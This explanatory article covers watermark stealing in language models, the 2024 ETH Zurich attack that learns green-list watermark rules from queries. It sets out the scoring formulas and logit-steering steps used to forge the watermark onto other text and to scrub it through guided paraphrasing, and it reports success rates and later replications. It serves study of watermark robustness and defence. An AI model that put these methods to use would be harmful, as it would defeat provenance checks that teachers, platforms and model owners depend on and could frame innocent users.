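# Watermark stealing: how the hidden marks in AI-generated text can be learned and forged

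## How green-list watermarks work and why they were thought safe

Watermark stealing means learning the secret rules behind a language model's text watermark by querying the model and studying its answers. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) gave the first automated method for it. For under $50 in query costs, the ETH Zurich researchers could forge a model's watermark on other text and remove it from the model's own text, with average success above 80%.

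A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but a detector can test for. It lets the model's owner check whether a passage came from that model. Because the pattern is deliberate and follows a known rule, its designers can calculate how often it would appear by chance. Most other detectors look for accidental traces of machine writing, and their error rates vary with the kind of text being checked.

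### From scores to marked text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Here l(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Often several tokens would work about equally well, so the system can favour some of them without readers noticing.

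Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used that room to hide a signal. Before each new token, their system feeds the preceding token and a secret key, a number known only to the model's owner, into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The system uses the output to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, containing the rest. It then adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. The split changes at each step because the preceding token changes.

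With δ = 2, the boost multiplies the odds of a green token by exp(2), or about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and the model has no strong preference, the boost raises the total probability of green tokens from 25% to about 71%. If the model is 99% sure of one token and that token is red, the boost raises the green total only from 1% to about 7%, and the red token still appears about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore affects the text mostly where the model has several plausible options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a stricter version as a proof of concept. It bans red tokens outright, which can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

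The gentler rule leaves little signal in predictable text. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model reproduced a sports report almost word for word from memory, and the passage had slightly fewer green tokens than chance would give.

Later designs also start from the split between green and red lists. *BiMark* (2025) adapts it by assigning colours with coin flips. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) includes comparisons with SelfHash, which derives from the 2023 scheme and was the main target of the stealing attack.

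### The detector's arithmetic

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector recomputes the green list at each position of a text and counts how many tokens fall on it. Someone writing without the key hits the green list about a fraction γ of the time, by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that expectation, in units of standard deviation:

z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

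L is the length of the text in tokens. With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 100 green tokens scores z = (100 − 50) / 6.1, or about 8.2.

The owner must then choose a threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked text that the detector wrongly flags. The formula predicts a rate of 1 in 1,000 at z = 3.09, which is about 69 green tokens in this 200-token example. An honest writer whose text reached that count by chance would be wrongly accused.

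The same calculation gives a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. It equals 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Jovanović and colleagues write Φ(z) instead, which must be a slip because Φ(z) approaches 1 for heavily watermarked text, and the p-values in their tables are tiny for successful forgeries. For z = 8.2, the p-value is far below one in a trillion.

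Real text departs slightly from the formula. When a phrase recurs, its tokens get the same colours each time, so repeating a phrase that happens to be mostly green can inflate the green count. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that short texts needed a threshold closer to 4 for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In longer texts the threshold settled near 3.09, provided the detector counted each repeated phrase only once.

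The test works very well on unaltered text. In the original experiments, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it detected 98.4% of watermarked texts about 200 tokens long at a threshold of z = 4, and no run of roughly 500 texts produced more than one false positive.

### How much context each variant uses

The schemes that Jovanović and colleagues attacked all use this detector. They differ mainly in which preceding tokens, called the context, they use with the key to determine the green list.

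*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposed Unigram, a scheme that uses no context. The key alone determines a single green list, which applies at every position in every text. The original scheme uses one token of context, so each token in the vocabulary has its own green list for the token that follows it.

Sum and SelfHash both look back three tokens. Sum adds the numbers for those three tokens and combines the total with the key. The order of the tokens does not matter, but replacing any one of them changes the total and therefore the whole green list.

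SelfHash is more intricate. It first gives each token a number by means of a hash function, a fixed scrambling rule. It then computes the seed for the green list from the three preceding tokens and also from the candidate, the token that the model is considering for the next position:

seed = min{H(T₁), H(T₂), H(T₃), H(T)} × key × H(T)

T₁ to T₃ are the preceding tokens, T is the candidate and H is the hash function. Since the candidate helps to determine the list, the system has to test candidates one at a time. It builds the list that a candidate would produce and, if the candidate is on it, raises that candidate's logit. Its designers ran the check only on the 40 tokens with the highest logits, because a boost to the others would rarely matter.

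The minimum in the formula is there for robustness. Only the token with the smallest hash counts, so an editor can often change one of the other preceding tokens and leave the candidate's colour as it was. (The designers count the candidate as part of the context and describe SelfHash as having a width of four. Jovanović and colleagues describe the same scheme as having a width of three.)

### Spoofing, scrubbing and the trade-off between them

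Attackers can fool a watermark detector in two ways. Spoofing is producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. It mainly harms the model's owner, who may be blamed for abusive or dangerous text the model never wrote. Some watermarks also encode which customer requested a text, so a forgery could incriminate an innocent user. Scrubbing is rewriting watermarked text so that the detector no longer detects the watermark. It harms people who rely on the detector, such as a teacher checking essays for plagiarism or a shopping site filtering out fake reviews.

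Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had already spoofed the original one-token scheme by hand. They queried a small watermarked model a million times, recorded which words followed which among 181 common English words, and used the frequencies to estimate a green list for each word. They built a tool that showed these lists to a person composing sentences. They measured the attack by the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen watermarked text higher than a randomly chosen human one. The AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3% when the handmade forgeries were used as the human texts, which means the forgeries nearly always scored higher than the watermarked text.

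This attack posed a limited threat. A person had to write every forgery from a tiny vocabulary, and Jovanović and colleagues found the querying method unusable on models tuned to follow instructions, which are the models most people use. The attack also depended on the scheme using only one previous word as context, which left just 32,761 ordered pairs to observe among 181 words. With three previous words, there would be more than a billion combinations.

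Kirchenbauer and colleagues had made the same point about full vocabularies in their first paper. They estimated that tabulating every green list by brute force takes about V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of context tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens when h is 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ when h is 3. They thought a partial attack on the one-token scheme was conceivable, but that brute force would be ineffective against much longer contexts.

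Longer contexts make the watermark easier to remove by paraphrasing, though. If three tokens determine each green list, changing one word disturbs the lists at the next three positions. Unigram uses the same list at every position, so an edit affects only the tokens it touches. Zhao and colleagues proved that Unigram withstands about twice as many edits as the one-token scheme. In one of their tests, ChatGPT paraphrased the watermarked texts, and at a false positive rate of 1% the detector still caught 87% of the Unigram texts, against 57% for the one-token scheme.

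This suggested that designers had to trade resistance to spoofing against resistance to scrubbing. A longer context makes the rules harder to learn, and so makes the watermark harder to spoof, but also easier to scrub. SelfHash seemed to avoid part of this trade-off because its long context helped keep the rules secret, while its minimum rule limited the damage from each edit.

### What researchers believed by early 2024

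By then, interest in watermarks had spread well beyond research. Jovanović and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet among the companies that had pledged to watermark their products, and they cite a US executive order calling for watermarking standards and the coming EU AI Act. The best-known pledge was part of the voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), it concerned audio and visual content. The passage that ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, quoted from the White House document does not mention text either. Jovanović and colleagues knew of no text watermark in use when they wrote. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, which works differently, later that year.

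Researchers treated SelfHash as safe from spoofing largely because they knew of no working attack. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) tied the difficulty of spoofing directly to the length of the context and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated an attack on longer contexts.

Unigram uses the same green list whatever the preceding text. Its designers conceded that an attacker might learn this list, but argued that a meaningful attack would be surprisingly hard in practice and that the owner could replace the list from time to time. To test this, they collected 0.7 million tokens from a watermarked model and guessed that a token was green if it appeared at least as often there as in human writing. The guesses were better than chance but unreliable. They then tried to evade the detector by swapping green words for red synonyms. Even when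 they used the true list, this lowered the detector's AUROC only to 84% and badly damaged the prose. The experiment was a fair test of one crude form of scrubbing, but weak evidence about spoofing, because a forger does not need the whole list and can stick to the tokens that are most clearly green.

More data supported the claim that watermarks resist scrubbing, at least for long texts. If a paraphrase leaves even a slight excess of green tokens, the detector can find it once the text is long enough. With γ = 0.25, a text with 30% green tokens instead of 25% reaches z = 3.09 after about 716 tokens. In the reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrite watermarked passages of about 600 tokens, and the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.9. They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the mark by paraphrasing, with prizes for the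 best attempts. The detector still recognised the students' versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Most of these experiments used the one-token scheme, though the machine paraphrasing tests also covered SelfHash.

All of these paraphrasers, human and machine, worked without access to the green lists, although the text was known to be watermarked. In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered what would happen if the key leaked. A paraphrasing model could then subtract δ from the green tokens instead of adding it, leaving no signal. They proposed choosing a context long enough that an attacker could not easily discover the key, or using many keys at once.

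## How the attack learns the rules and uses them

Jovanović and colleagues got around the brute-force estimate by approximating the watermark's rules rather than recovering the key or a complete green list. Their attacker collects text from the watermarked model, finds which tokens appear unusually often after common phrases, and then steers a different model towards or away from those tokens.

### What the attacker knows

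The attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model and read its complete answers, as any customer can, but sees no logits or probabilities. The attacker knows that the model has a watermark and how the scheme works, including γ, δ and the number of context tokens, but doesn't know the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in security research that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A later paper on defences, *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025), makes the same assumption. The attacker also has their own language model, such as an open model, whose logits they can change.

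Knowing the watermarking scheme helps an attacker a lot, but a real attacker might not know it. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a green-list watermark that depends only on the preceding token. Forgeries built from statistics on that token had an AUROC of 0.997, so the detector almost always scored them above ordinary text. Forgeries built from statistics on the two tokens before it reached only 0.540, barely better than chance.

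Jovanović and colleagues vary two conditions, one of which is access to the detector. In the harder case, the detector is private. In the easier case, the attacker can submit any text and learn whether the detector flags it, and so can produce several forgeries and keep one that it flags. They left out detectors that return the exact z-score, because an attacker could learn the green lists by changing one word and seeing whether the score rose.

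In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of detector access help an attacker who has not learned the green lists. In one test on a green-list watermark, the attacker tried to forge the mark by rephrasing human text, and succeeded 0.4% of the time with no detector, 1.1% with a yes-or-no detector and 78.6% with a detector that scored every token. An attacker trying to remove the mark uses a yes-or-no answer mainly to know when to stop editing. Milis and colleagues note that current deployments have no public detector, which makes an attack without one the more realistic case.

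The other condition is access to the model's unwatermarked text, which shows how the model would write without the watermark. An attacker may have answers collected before the owner introduced the watermark, and such collections already exist for ChatGPT and Claude. Without one, the attacker can give the same prompts to their own model and use its answers instead. This adds errors, because two models choose words differently for reasons unrelated to any watermark, but Jovanović and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to the attack's success. Their main experiments use the harder version of both conditions.

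### Scoring a token

The attacker splits every answer into tokens and records which token followed each run of three, called the context, then does the same with ordinary text. The counts give estimates of p_w(T | context), how often token T follows a given context in watermarked text, and p_b(T | context), how often it does so in ordinary text. SelfHash and Sum don't depend on the order of the context tokens, so the attacker can pool counts from up to six orderings of the same three tokens.

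(The attacker splits the text with their own model's tokenizer, since they may not know the owner's. A mismatch can be costly. When Zhang and colleagues ran this attack against a watermarked model called OPT-2.7b, forgeries written with the same model had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.74 for forgeries written with Qwen2.5-7b, which has a different vocabulary.)

Comparing the two frequencies works because the watermark moves green and red tokens in opposite directions. Let G be the total probability that the model would give to green tokens without the watermark. The softmax formula then gives these ratios:

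green token: p_w / p_b = exp(δ) / (G × exp(δ) + 1 − G)

red token: p_w / p_b = 1 / (G × exp(δ) + 1 − G)

The green ratio is always at least 1, and the red ratio is at most 1. With δ = 2 and G = 0.25, the green ratio is about 2.8 and the red ratio is about 0.39. If the model is already 99% sure of a green token, the green ratio is only about 1.01. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from predictable phrases, and the detector gets almost no evidence from them either.

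With perfect estimates, the attacker could read a token's colour from whether its ratio was above or below 1. Real estimates come from limited samples, so Jovanović and colleagues turn the ratio into a score that expresses confidence that the token is green:

s(T, context) = min(p_w / p_b, c) / c if p_w / p_b ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The constant c caps the ratio, and dividing by c keeps the score between 0 and 1. Jovanović and colleagues set c to 2. Suppose "best" follows "one of the" with a frequency of 0.06 in watermarked text and 0.04 in ordinary text (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 1.5 and the score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the watermarked frequency were 0.12, the ratio would be 3, the cap would reduce it to 2, and the score would be 1. If the watermarked frequency were 0.03, the ratio would fall below 1, so the score would be 0.

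The cap limits the influence of flukes, such as a rare token that appears five times in one collection and once in the other. The formula is still fairly crude. When c is 2, the score jumps from 0 to 0.5 as the ratio reaches 1, so a token with a tiny accidental excess gets half the maximum score. Jovanović and colleagues suggest a more elaborate formula might improve the attack, though Zhang and colleagues kept the same formula in their own attack.

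### Filling the gaps with partial contexts

The number of possible three-token contexts grows as the cube of the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives a trillion contexts. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens each, for a total of at most 24 million tokens. Most contexts never appear in a collection of that size, and many others appear only once or twice. When an estimate depends on very few occurrences, the attack sets the score to 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that the token looks red or that the attacker has too little evidence.

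Common phrases recur often enough to give useful scores. For rarer ones, the attacker can use statistics for part of the phrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose collection contains "one of the" but not "two of the". The attacker has no statistics on which tokens follow "two of the", but may have plenty on which follow "the", and even more on how often each token appears overall.

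How much those statistics reveal about the green list depends on the scheme. They reveal little in Sum, because every context token affects the list. They reveal more in SelfHash, because a candidate's colour depends only on the candidate itself and the token with the smallest hash value.

Suppose the hash values are 71 for "two", 12 for "of", 40 for "the" and 55 for the candidate "best". The smallest belongs to "of", so "of" and "best" determine the colour of "best". "Best" therefore has the same colour after "one of the" and "some of our", provided none of the other words has a hash value below 12. Statistics on how often "best" appears soon after "of" thus combine many examples in which "best" has the same colour.

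The attack infers from the data which context token has the smallest hash value. For each context token, it lists a score for every token in the vocabulary given that context token alone, and it makes another such list for each pair of context tokens. If "of" has the smallest hash value, the list for "of" and "the" together should resemble the list for "of" more than the list for "the". Jovanović and colleagues measure the resemblance by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists are proportional. They accept a token as the one with the smallest hash value, written T_min, only if this pattern holds when it is paired with each of the other two context tokens.

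When the candidate has the smallest hash value, the context has no effect and the candidate always gets the same colour. If a token has a very small hash value and that colour is green, it gets the boost almost everywhere, so it appears more often in watermarked text overall. The score s(T, {}), which ignores the context, detects this increase.

For SelfHash, Jovanović and colleagues combine the evidence as follows:

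s*(T) = [s(T, {T₁, T₂, T₃}) + 0.5 × s(T, {T_min}) + 0.25 × s(T, {})] / 1.75

The full context gets the most weight because it carries the strongest signal when there is enough data. Dividing by 1.75, the sum of the weights, keeps the combined score between 0 and 1. If the three scores are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.6, the combined score is (0.75 + 0.4 + 0.15) / 1.75, or about 0.74. If the attacker has never seen the full context, the first score is 0 and the combined score is (0 + 0.4 + 0.15) / 1.75, or about 0.31, which still gives the attacker a reason to prefer this token, though a weaker one. Without the full context, the combined score cannot exceed 0.43.

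For other schemes, the attack drops the terms that do not apply. With Unigram, only the context-free score matters. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) makes the general point that a watermark's weak spot depends on what its key is read from. Zhang and colleagues found that partial contexts could even weaken the attack. Against a green-list watermark that reads one context token, forgeries based on the full context alone had an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the other two terms lowered it to 0.70. Partial contexts therefore seem more useful for attacking SelfHash than as a general improvement.

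### Forging and removing with the same scores

To forge the watermark, the attacker has their own model write the text and adjusts its logits before each token:

new l(T) = l(T) + δ_att × s*(T)

This rule closely resembles the owner's, except that the size of the boost depends on how green the token appears. The constant δ_att sets the boost's overall strength. If δ_att were 2, a token with a score of 0.74 would have 1.48 added to its logit, which would multiply its odds against a token with a score of 0 by about 4.4. The attacker's model still supplies the original logits, so the text can answer any prompt the attacker chooses. With a paraphrasing model, the attacker can also add the watermark to existing human text.

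To remove the watermark, the attacker runs watermarked text through a paraphrasing model and makes δ_att negative. In the same example, the odds of the suspected green token fall by a factor of 4.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had considered this kind of subtraction only for a leaked key, but Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could do it with a learned approximation of the rules.

An attacker can use the learned scores to forge a watermark by choosing more green tokens, or to remove (scrub) one by choosing fewer. Earlier researchers had discussed learning the rules only as a way to forge watermarks. Jovanović and colleagues credit Wu and Chandrasekaran with independently finding, at about the same time, that the rules also help with scrubbing. Wu and Chandrasekaran's attack has to query the watermarked model again for each token it generates, while the Zurich attack needs no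 further queries once the attacker has the scores.

This weakens the argument for trading resistance to forgery against resistance to removal. A short context still makes the watermark harder to remove by paraphrasing without knowing the rules. But it also makes the rules easier to learn, and knowing them helps with removal as much as with forgery.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, classify attacks by the information they recover and what an attacker can do with it. They describe the Zurich scores as a reusable count table that can guide removal or forgery. They also note that forgers usually need to learn something about the watermark first, while many scrubbing methods just rewrite the text. Learned rules are therefore close to essential for writing new forgeries, but are only one of several aids to scrubbing.

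### Why an approximation is enough

The detector counts green tokens over the whole text, so the attacker can misclassify many tokens and still succeed. With γ = 0.25, a text of 450 tokens contains about 112 green tokens by chance and reaches z = 3.09 at 141, so a forgery can pass with only 31% green tokens.

Suppose a forger's scores help at only half of the positions, raising the share of green tokens there to 60%, while the share at the other half stays at 25%. The expected total is about 191 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 8.6. Even if the scores helped at fewer than one position in five, the expected total would still reach the threshold.

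Longer texts make forgery easier still, for the same reason that they help a watermark survive paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave this formula for the length a text needs to reach a threshold z:

L = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

Here ε is the relative excess over chance. Doubling the excess cuts the required length to a quarter. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 3.09, a text in which 35% of the tokens are green reaches the threshold at about 179 tokens.

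Longer texts are harder to scrub, because the scrubber has to bring the share of green tokens closer to chance. Approximate knowledge of the rules can still be enough, since extra red tokens in one place can offset green tokens that survive elsewhere. For example, a 900-token paraphrase might keep the original wording in a fifth of its positions, and 60% of those might be green. If 25% of the remaining positions are green, as in a blind paraphrase, the total is 32% and z is about 4.8. If using the learned scores lowers that 25% to 20%, the total falls to 28% and z to about 2.1, below the detection threshold of 3.09.

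The errors in a forgery follow a pattern. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised forger who knows a token's colour only if that token and its context appeared together in the collected text. Everywhere else, the forger chooses without regard to colour. Green tokens therefore cluster in phrases that were common in the forger's data, but the standard detector misses this because it counts green tokens regardless of their position.

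## What the experiments found and how far the results reach

Jovanović and colleagues tested the attack on two Llama models, open language models from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They watermarked the models with each green-list scheme in turn. To learn the rules, they sent 30,000 prompts drawn from news-like web pages and collected the answers. They ran the models themselves, but the same number of queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices.

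### How the researchers counted a success

The test prompts came from other datasets, so the attacker could not succeed just by repeating phrases from the news pages. The spoofing tests used four sets of 100 prompts: creative writing, book reports, fake news stories and strongly harmful requests. The attacker's model answered each prompt five times, with answers averaging about 450 tokens.

A forgery counted as successful only if it triggered a detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10, averaged over style, consistency and accuracy. The quality requirement matters because a forger can always add more green tokens by writing worse text. One rejected forgery kept repeating "the most incredible thing" and scored 3.67.

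For scrubbing, the paraphrase had to go undetected by the same detector and score at least 0.7 on P-SP, an automatic measure of how similar two passages are in meaning.

Many earlier studies used looser thresholds or averages such as AUROC. Jovanović and colleagues chose a low false positive rate because false accusations are harmful, but even this rate may be too high when many documents are checked. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) imagine a million documents, of which 1 in 1,000 carries the watermark. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones.

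### Forging the watermark

When the attacker used Mistral-7B, a small open model, 80–86% of the forgeries against SelfHash succeeded on creative writing and book reports, and 96–97% succeeded on fake news stories. Success rates for three other attacker models ranged from 55% to 97%, with the smallest model, Gemma-2B, scoring lowest. Gemma-2B's failures must have been mainly due to poor text quality, because its success rate was still 55% when the researchers tightened the detector's false positive rate to 1 in a million. The same change lowered Mistral-7B's success rates on creative writing and book reports to 64–79%.

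The forgery success rate did not drop on harmful prompts, even though the attacker had learned the watermark's rules only from answers to harmless ones. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused all the harmful prompts, but Mistral-7B refused only 4%, and 83–87% of its answers passed as watermarked text of good quality. When the researchers used the Dipper paraphraser to add the watermark to existing text, at least 74% of the forgeries succeeded.

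When the attacker could check five answers against the detector and keep the best one, success rose to 98–100%. Most of that gain comes from having five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Without a detector, the attacker has to guess which answer is best, and the researchers' rule for guessing did not help consistently.

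The attack needed fewer queries than the main experiments used. In a test on creative writing with the stricter rate of 1 in a million, the gains levelled off at around 10,000 queries, which would have cost about $14. In the same test, removing partial contexts (the statistics on parts of a three-token phrase) reduced the average success of the attack on SelfHash at 30,000 queries from about 80% to below 50%.

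These percentages depend somewhat on chance and tuning. When the researchers repeated the attack with four secret keys and 10,000 queries each, success ranged from 73% to 85%. After the main experiments, they tried other caps in the scoring function and found one that would have raised success to about 90%, but they did not rerun everything with it.

### Removing it from long texts

Plain paraphrasing removes most watermarks from texts under about 400 tokens, so Jovanović and colleagues tested scrubbing on longer texts. The watermarked answers averaged more than 1,000 tokens before paraphrasing and about 900 after.

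Dipper alone removed the SelfHash watermark from 0–3% of these texts, but from 76–90% with the learned scores guiding its word choices. Without the scores, the best method was running Dipper five times in a row, which worked on about 24% of texts on average. ChatGPT's paraphrases succeeded about 18% of the time. The scores also raised the success rate of Pegasus, a weaker paraphraser, from 4–15% to 40–84%, though less evenly.

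One sample text, a story about children playing capture the flag, had a z-score of 29.9 before paraphrasing. Dipper's ordinary paraphrase lowered it to 6.9, still far above the detection threshold of 3.09, and the paraphrase guided by the learned scores lowered it to 0.84. The guided paraphrase also added details that were not in the original, including "prophecies about betrayal and doom".

Against the one-token scheme, the attack reduced the number of green tokens more than it needed to. The median p-value after guided paraphrasing rounded to 1 in every test, which means most of the paraphrases contained fewer green tokens than ordinary text would. An attacker only needs to bring the number down to the level of chance, so a gentler version might have removed the watermark with less damage to the text.

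### What happened to the trade-off

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between resisting spoofing and resisting scrubbing "in fact does not hold", but their results for the four main schemes support a weaker conclusion. The spoofing figures below are for creative writing and harmful prompts, with Mistral-7B as the attacker's model. The scrubbing figures are for two sets of writing prompts.

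| Scheme | Context tokens | Spoofing success | Scrubbing with Dipper alone | Scrubbing with learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| One-token scheme | 1 | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 3 | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | 3 | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

An attacker who has learned the rules can scrub the first three schemes' watermarks most of the time, so their expected resistance to scrubbing largely disappears.

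Sum still fits the trade-off. It was the hardest of the four to forge and by far the easiest to remove without knowing the rules. The gap in forgery success was larger when a different attacker model, Llama2-7B, wrote the forgeries, with 22–43% success against Sum and 73–82% against SelfHash on the same prompts. A long context that depends on every token therefore still gives some protection against forgery.

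It is uncertain how much protection Sum provides. Even a 22% success rate is 220 times the detector's nominal false positive rate, and Mistral-7B reached 90% against Sum on fake news stories. Some of the attack's main features exploit SelfHash's minimum rule, and Jovanović and colleagues expect an attack designed for Sum to do better. In one test where the attacker had unwatermarked answers from the owner's model, the attack succeeded against Sum 79–83% of the time. But the owner and the attacker both used Mistral-7B in that test, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement.

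### Where the results may not apply

The experiments used a strong watermark, with δ set to 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. If a quarter of the tokens are green and the model has no strong preference, it picks a green token about 95% of the time, compared with 71% at δ = 2. The stronger setting makes the rules easier to learn, since red tokens fall to about 7% of their normal frequency instead of 39%. It also makes the watermark harder for an ordinary paraphraser to remove, because the original text contains more green tokens. A weaker watermark could therefore narrow the gap between guided and unguided scrubbing.

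The models were small even for 2024. The results may not carry over to larger models that make more predictable choices, because predictable text reveals little about the watermark's rules.

The assumption that the attacker knows the scheme may limit the results less than it seems to. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), a follow-up from ETH Zurich, concluded that most watermark schemes are easy to detect from outside and provided separate tests for three families, including green-list watermarks. An attacker who knows the family must still find the number of context tokens and the other settings.

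Automatic judges decided whether the forged texts were good enough, and some of their scores look too high. A forged email asking the city of Berkeley for a refund for a boring basketball camp continued after the signature with a stray half-sentence about the "overall budget", yet GPT-4 gave it 9 for consistency. GPT-4 also gave 10 for accuracy to an essay that mentioned Netflix's "physical storefronts", although the prompt had described a business that sent DVDs by mail. Jovanović and colleagues suspected the opposite bias on harmful prompts, where GPT-4 seemed to give lower scores for style and accuracy on ethical grounds.

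The experiments did not test the attack on a commercial service or include any monitoring for unusual requests. A real provider might notice 30,000 of them, limit queries or change keys.

### Later tests of the same attack

Li and colleagues reran the attack in their 2026 benchmark, MarkSec, calling it JSV after the three researchers' initials. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 100 prompts in each of four settings, which combined one or three context tokens with green lists covering a quarter or half of the vocabulary. The watermark was weaker, with δ = 2, and the target false positive rate was higher, at 1 in 100. They did not identify any of the settings as SelfHash.

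Two rates measure scrubbing. The attack success rate is the share of originally detected texts that the detector misses after the attack. The quality-constrained rate, QSR@3, is the share of all outputs that were detected before the attack, are undetected after it, and score at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, an open model built to judge text.

| Context tokens | Green share (γ) | JSV attack success rate | JSV QSR@3 | Dipper QSR@3 |
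|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 42% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | 48% | 80% |

JSV removed the watermark about as often as in 2024, but many of the resulting texts failed the quality test. Dipper, which uses no knowledge of the rules, did better in all four settings. It was the strongest general rewriting method there and also beat most of the other attacks based on stolen information. The exception was B4, which trains a model to imitate the watermarked one and uses it to guide the rewriting. B4 beat Dipper in two settings and came within three percentage points of it in the other two.

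The weaker watermark probably explains much of the difference from 2024, when Dipper alone succeeded only 26–38% of the time against the one-token scheme. If paraphrasing is already enough, the learned scores add little and can still damage the text. Li and colleagues also kept JSV's original steering strength, although the watermark was weaker. Prometheus gave JSV's texts average scores of 2.9 to 3.1, close to the cut-off, so a slightly more lenient judge could have changed the result considerably.

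JSV did far worse at spoofing. The detector accepted 0–1% of its forgeries, no more than the target false positive rate, and none of the accepted texts passed the quality test. In the same four settings, the detector accepted 98–100% of the forgeries made by DE-MARK, an attack that also uses the model's token scores, and 47–64% passed both the detector and the quality test. DE-MARK's results show that the watermark could be forged, so JSV scored low because it failed to learn the watermark.

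It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the method. Li and colleagues list a default of three context tokens for JSV. If they left it unchanged, it would not match the two one-token settings, but JSV did no better in the three-token settings. Zhang and colleagues had forged a watermark with the same attack on another model.

A third set of results, from *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), falls in between. An and colleagues tested JSV as a baseline for their own spoofing attack, using newer Llama models with δ = 3 and half the vocabulary green. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector accepted 4–28% of JSV's forgeries. An and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had less reason to tune JSV, but their result and MarkSec's both suggest that the 80% figure does not necessarily hold for weaker watermarks and newer models.

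However, weakening the watermark to hinder forgers would also make it harder for owners to detect their own model's output. With the settings used in MarkSec's JSV spoofing runs, the detector recognised only 64–75% of the genuine watermarked text.

### How other researchers received the paper

The 2024 results contradicted Kirchenbauer and colleagues' view that SelfHash's longer context would "secure the watermark", and Zhao and colleagues' confidence in Unigram. They also showed that being long does not reliably protect a text from scrubbing once the attacker has learned the watermark's rules.

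Jovanović and colleagues aimed part of their criticism at *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that had suggested watermarks might be ready for use. It found that Llama 2 and Mistral models could watermark ordinary prose with minimal loss of quality, and that the detector needed fewer than 100 tokens to find the watermark. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed only half of the best scheme's watermarks. But Piet and colleagues had also warned that more sophisticated attacks could remove any watermark.

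MIT Technology Review covered the work in March 2024 in *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland told the magazine that the research "underscores the importance of exercising caution" in deploying such detectors on a large scale. Feizi also said the findings confirmed that known weaknesses extended to the most advanced chatbots, but experiments on two small Llama models are not enough to establish that. Feizi was not part of the Zurich team but had co-written the 2023 paper by Sadasivan and colleagues that forged the one-token watermark by hand.

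The article's opening described the attacks as making watermarks useless. Jovanović was more positive, telling the magazine that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI-generated content, though not ready for large-scale use. "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," Jovanović said. Robin Staab, another of the researchers, said the best current schemes fell short of what regulators were asking for.

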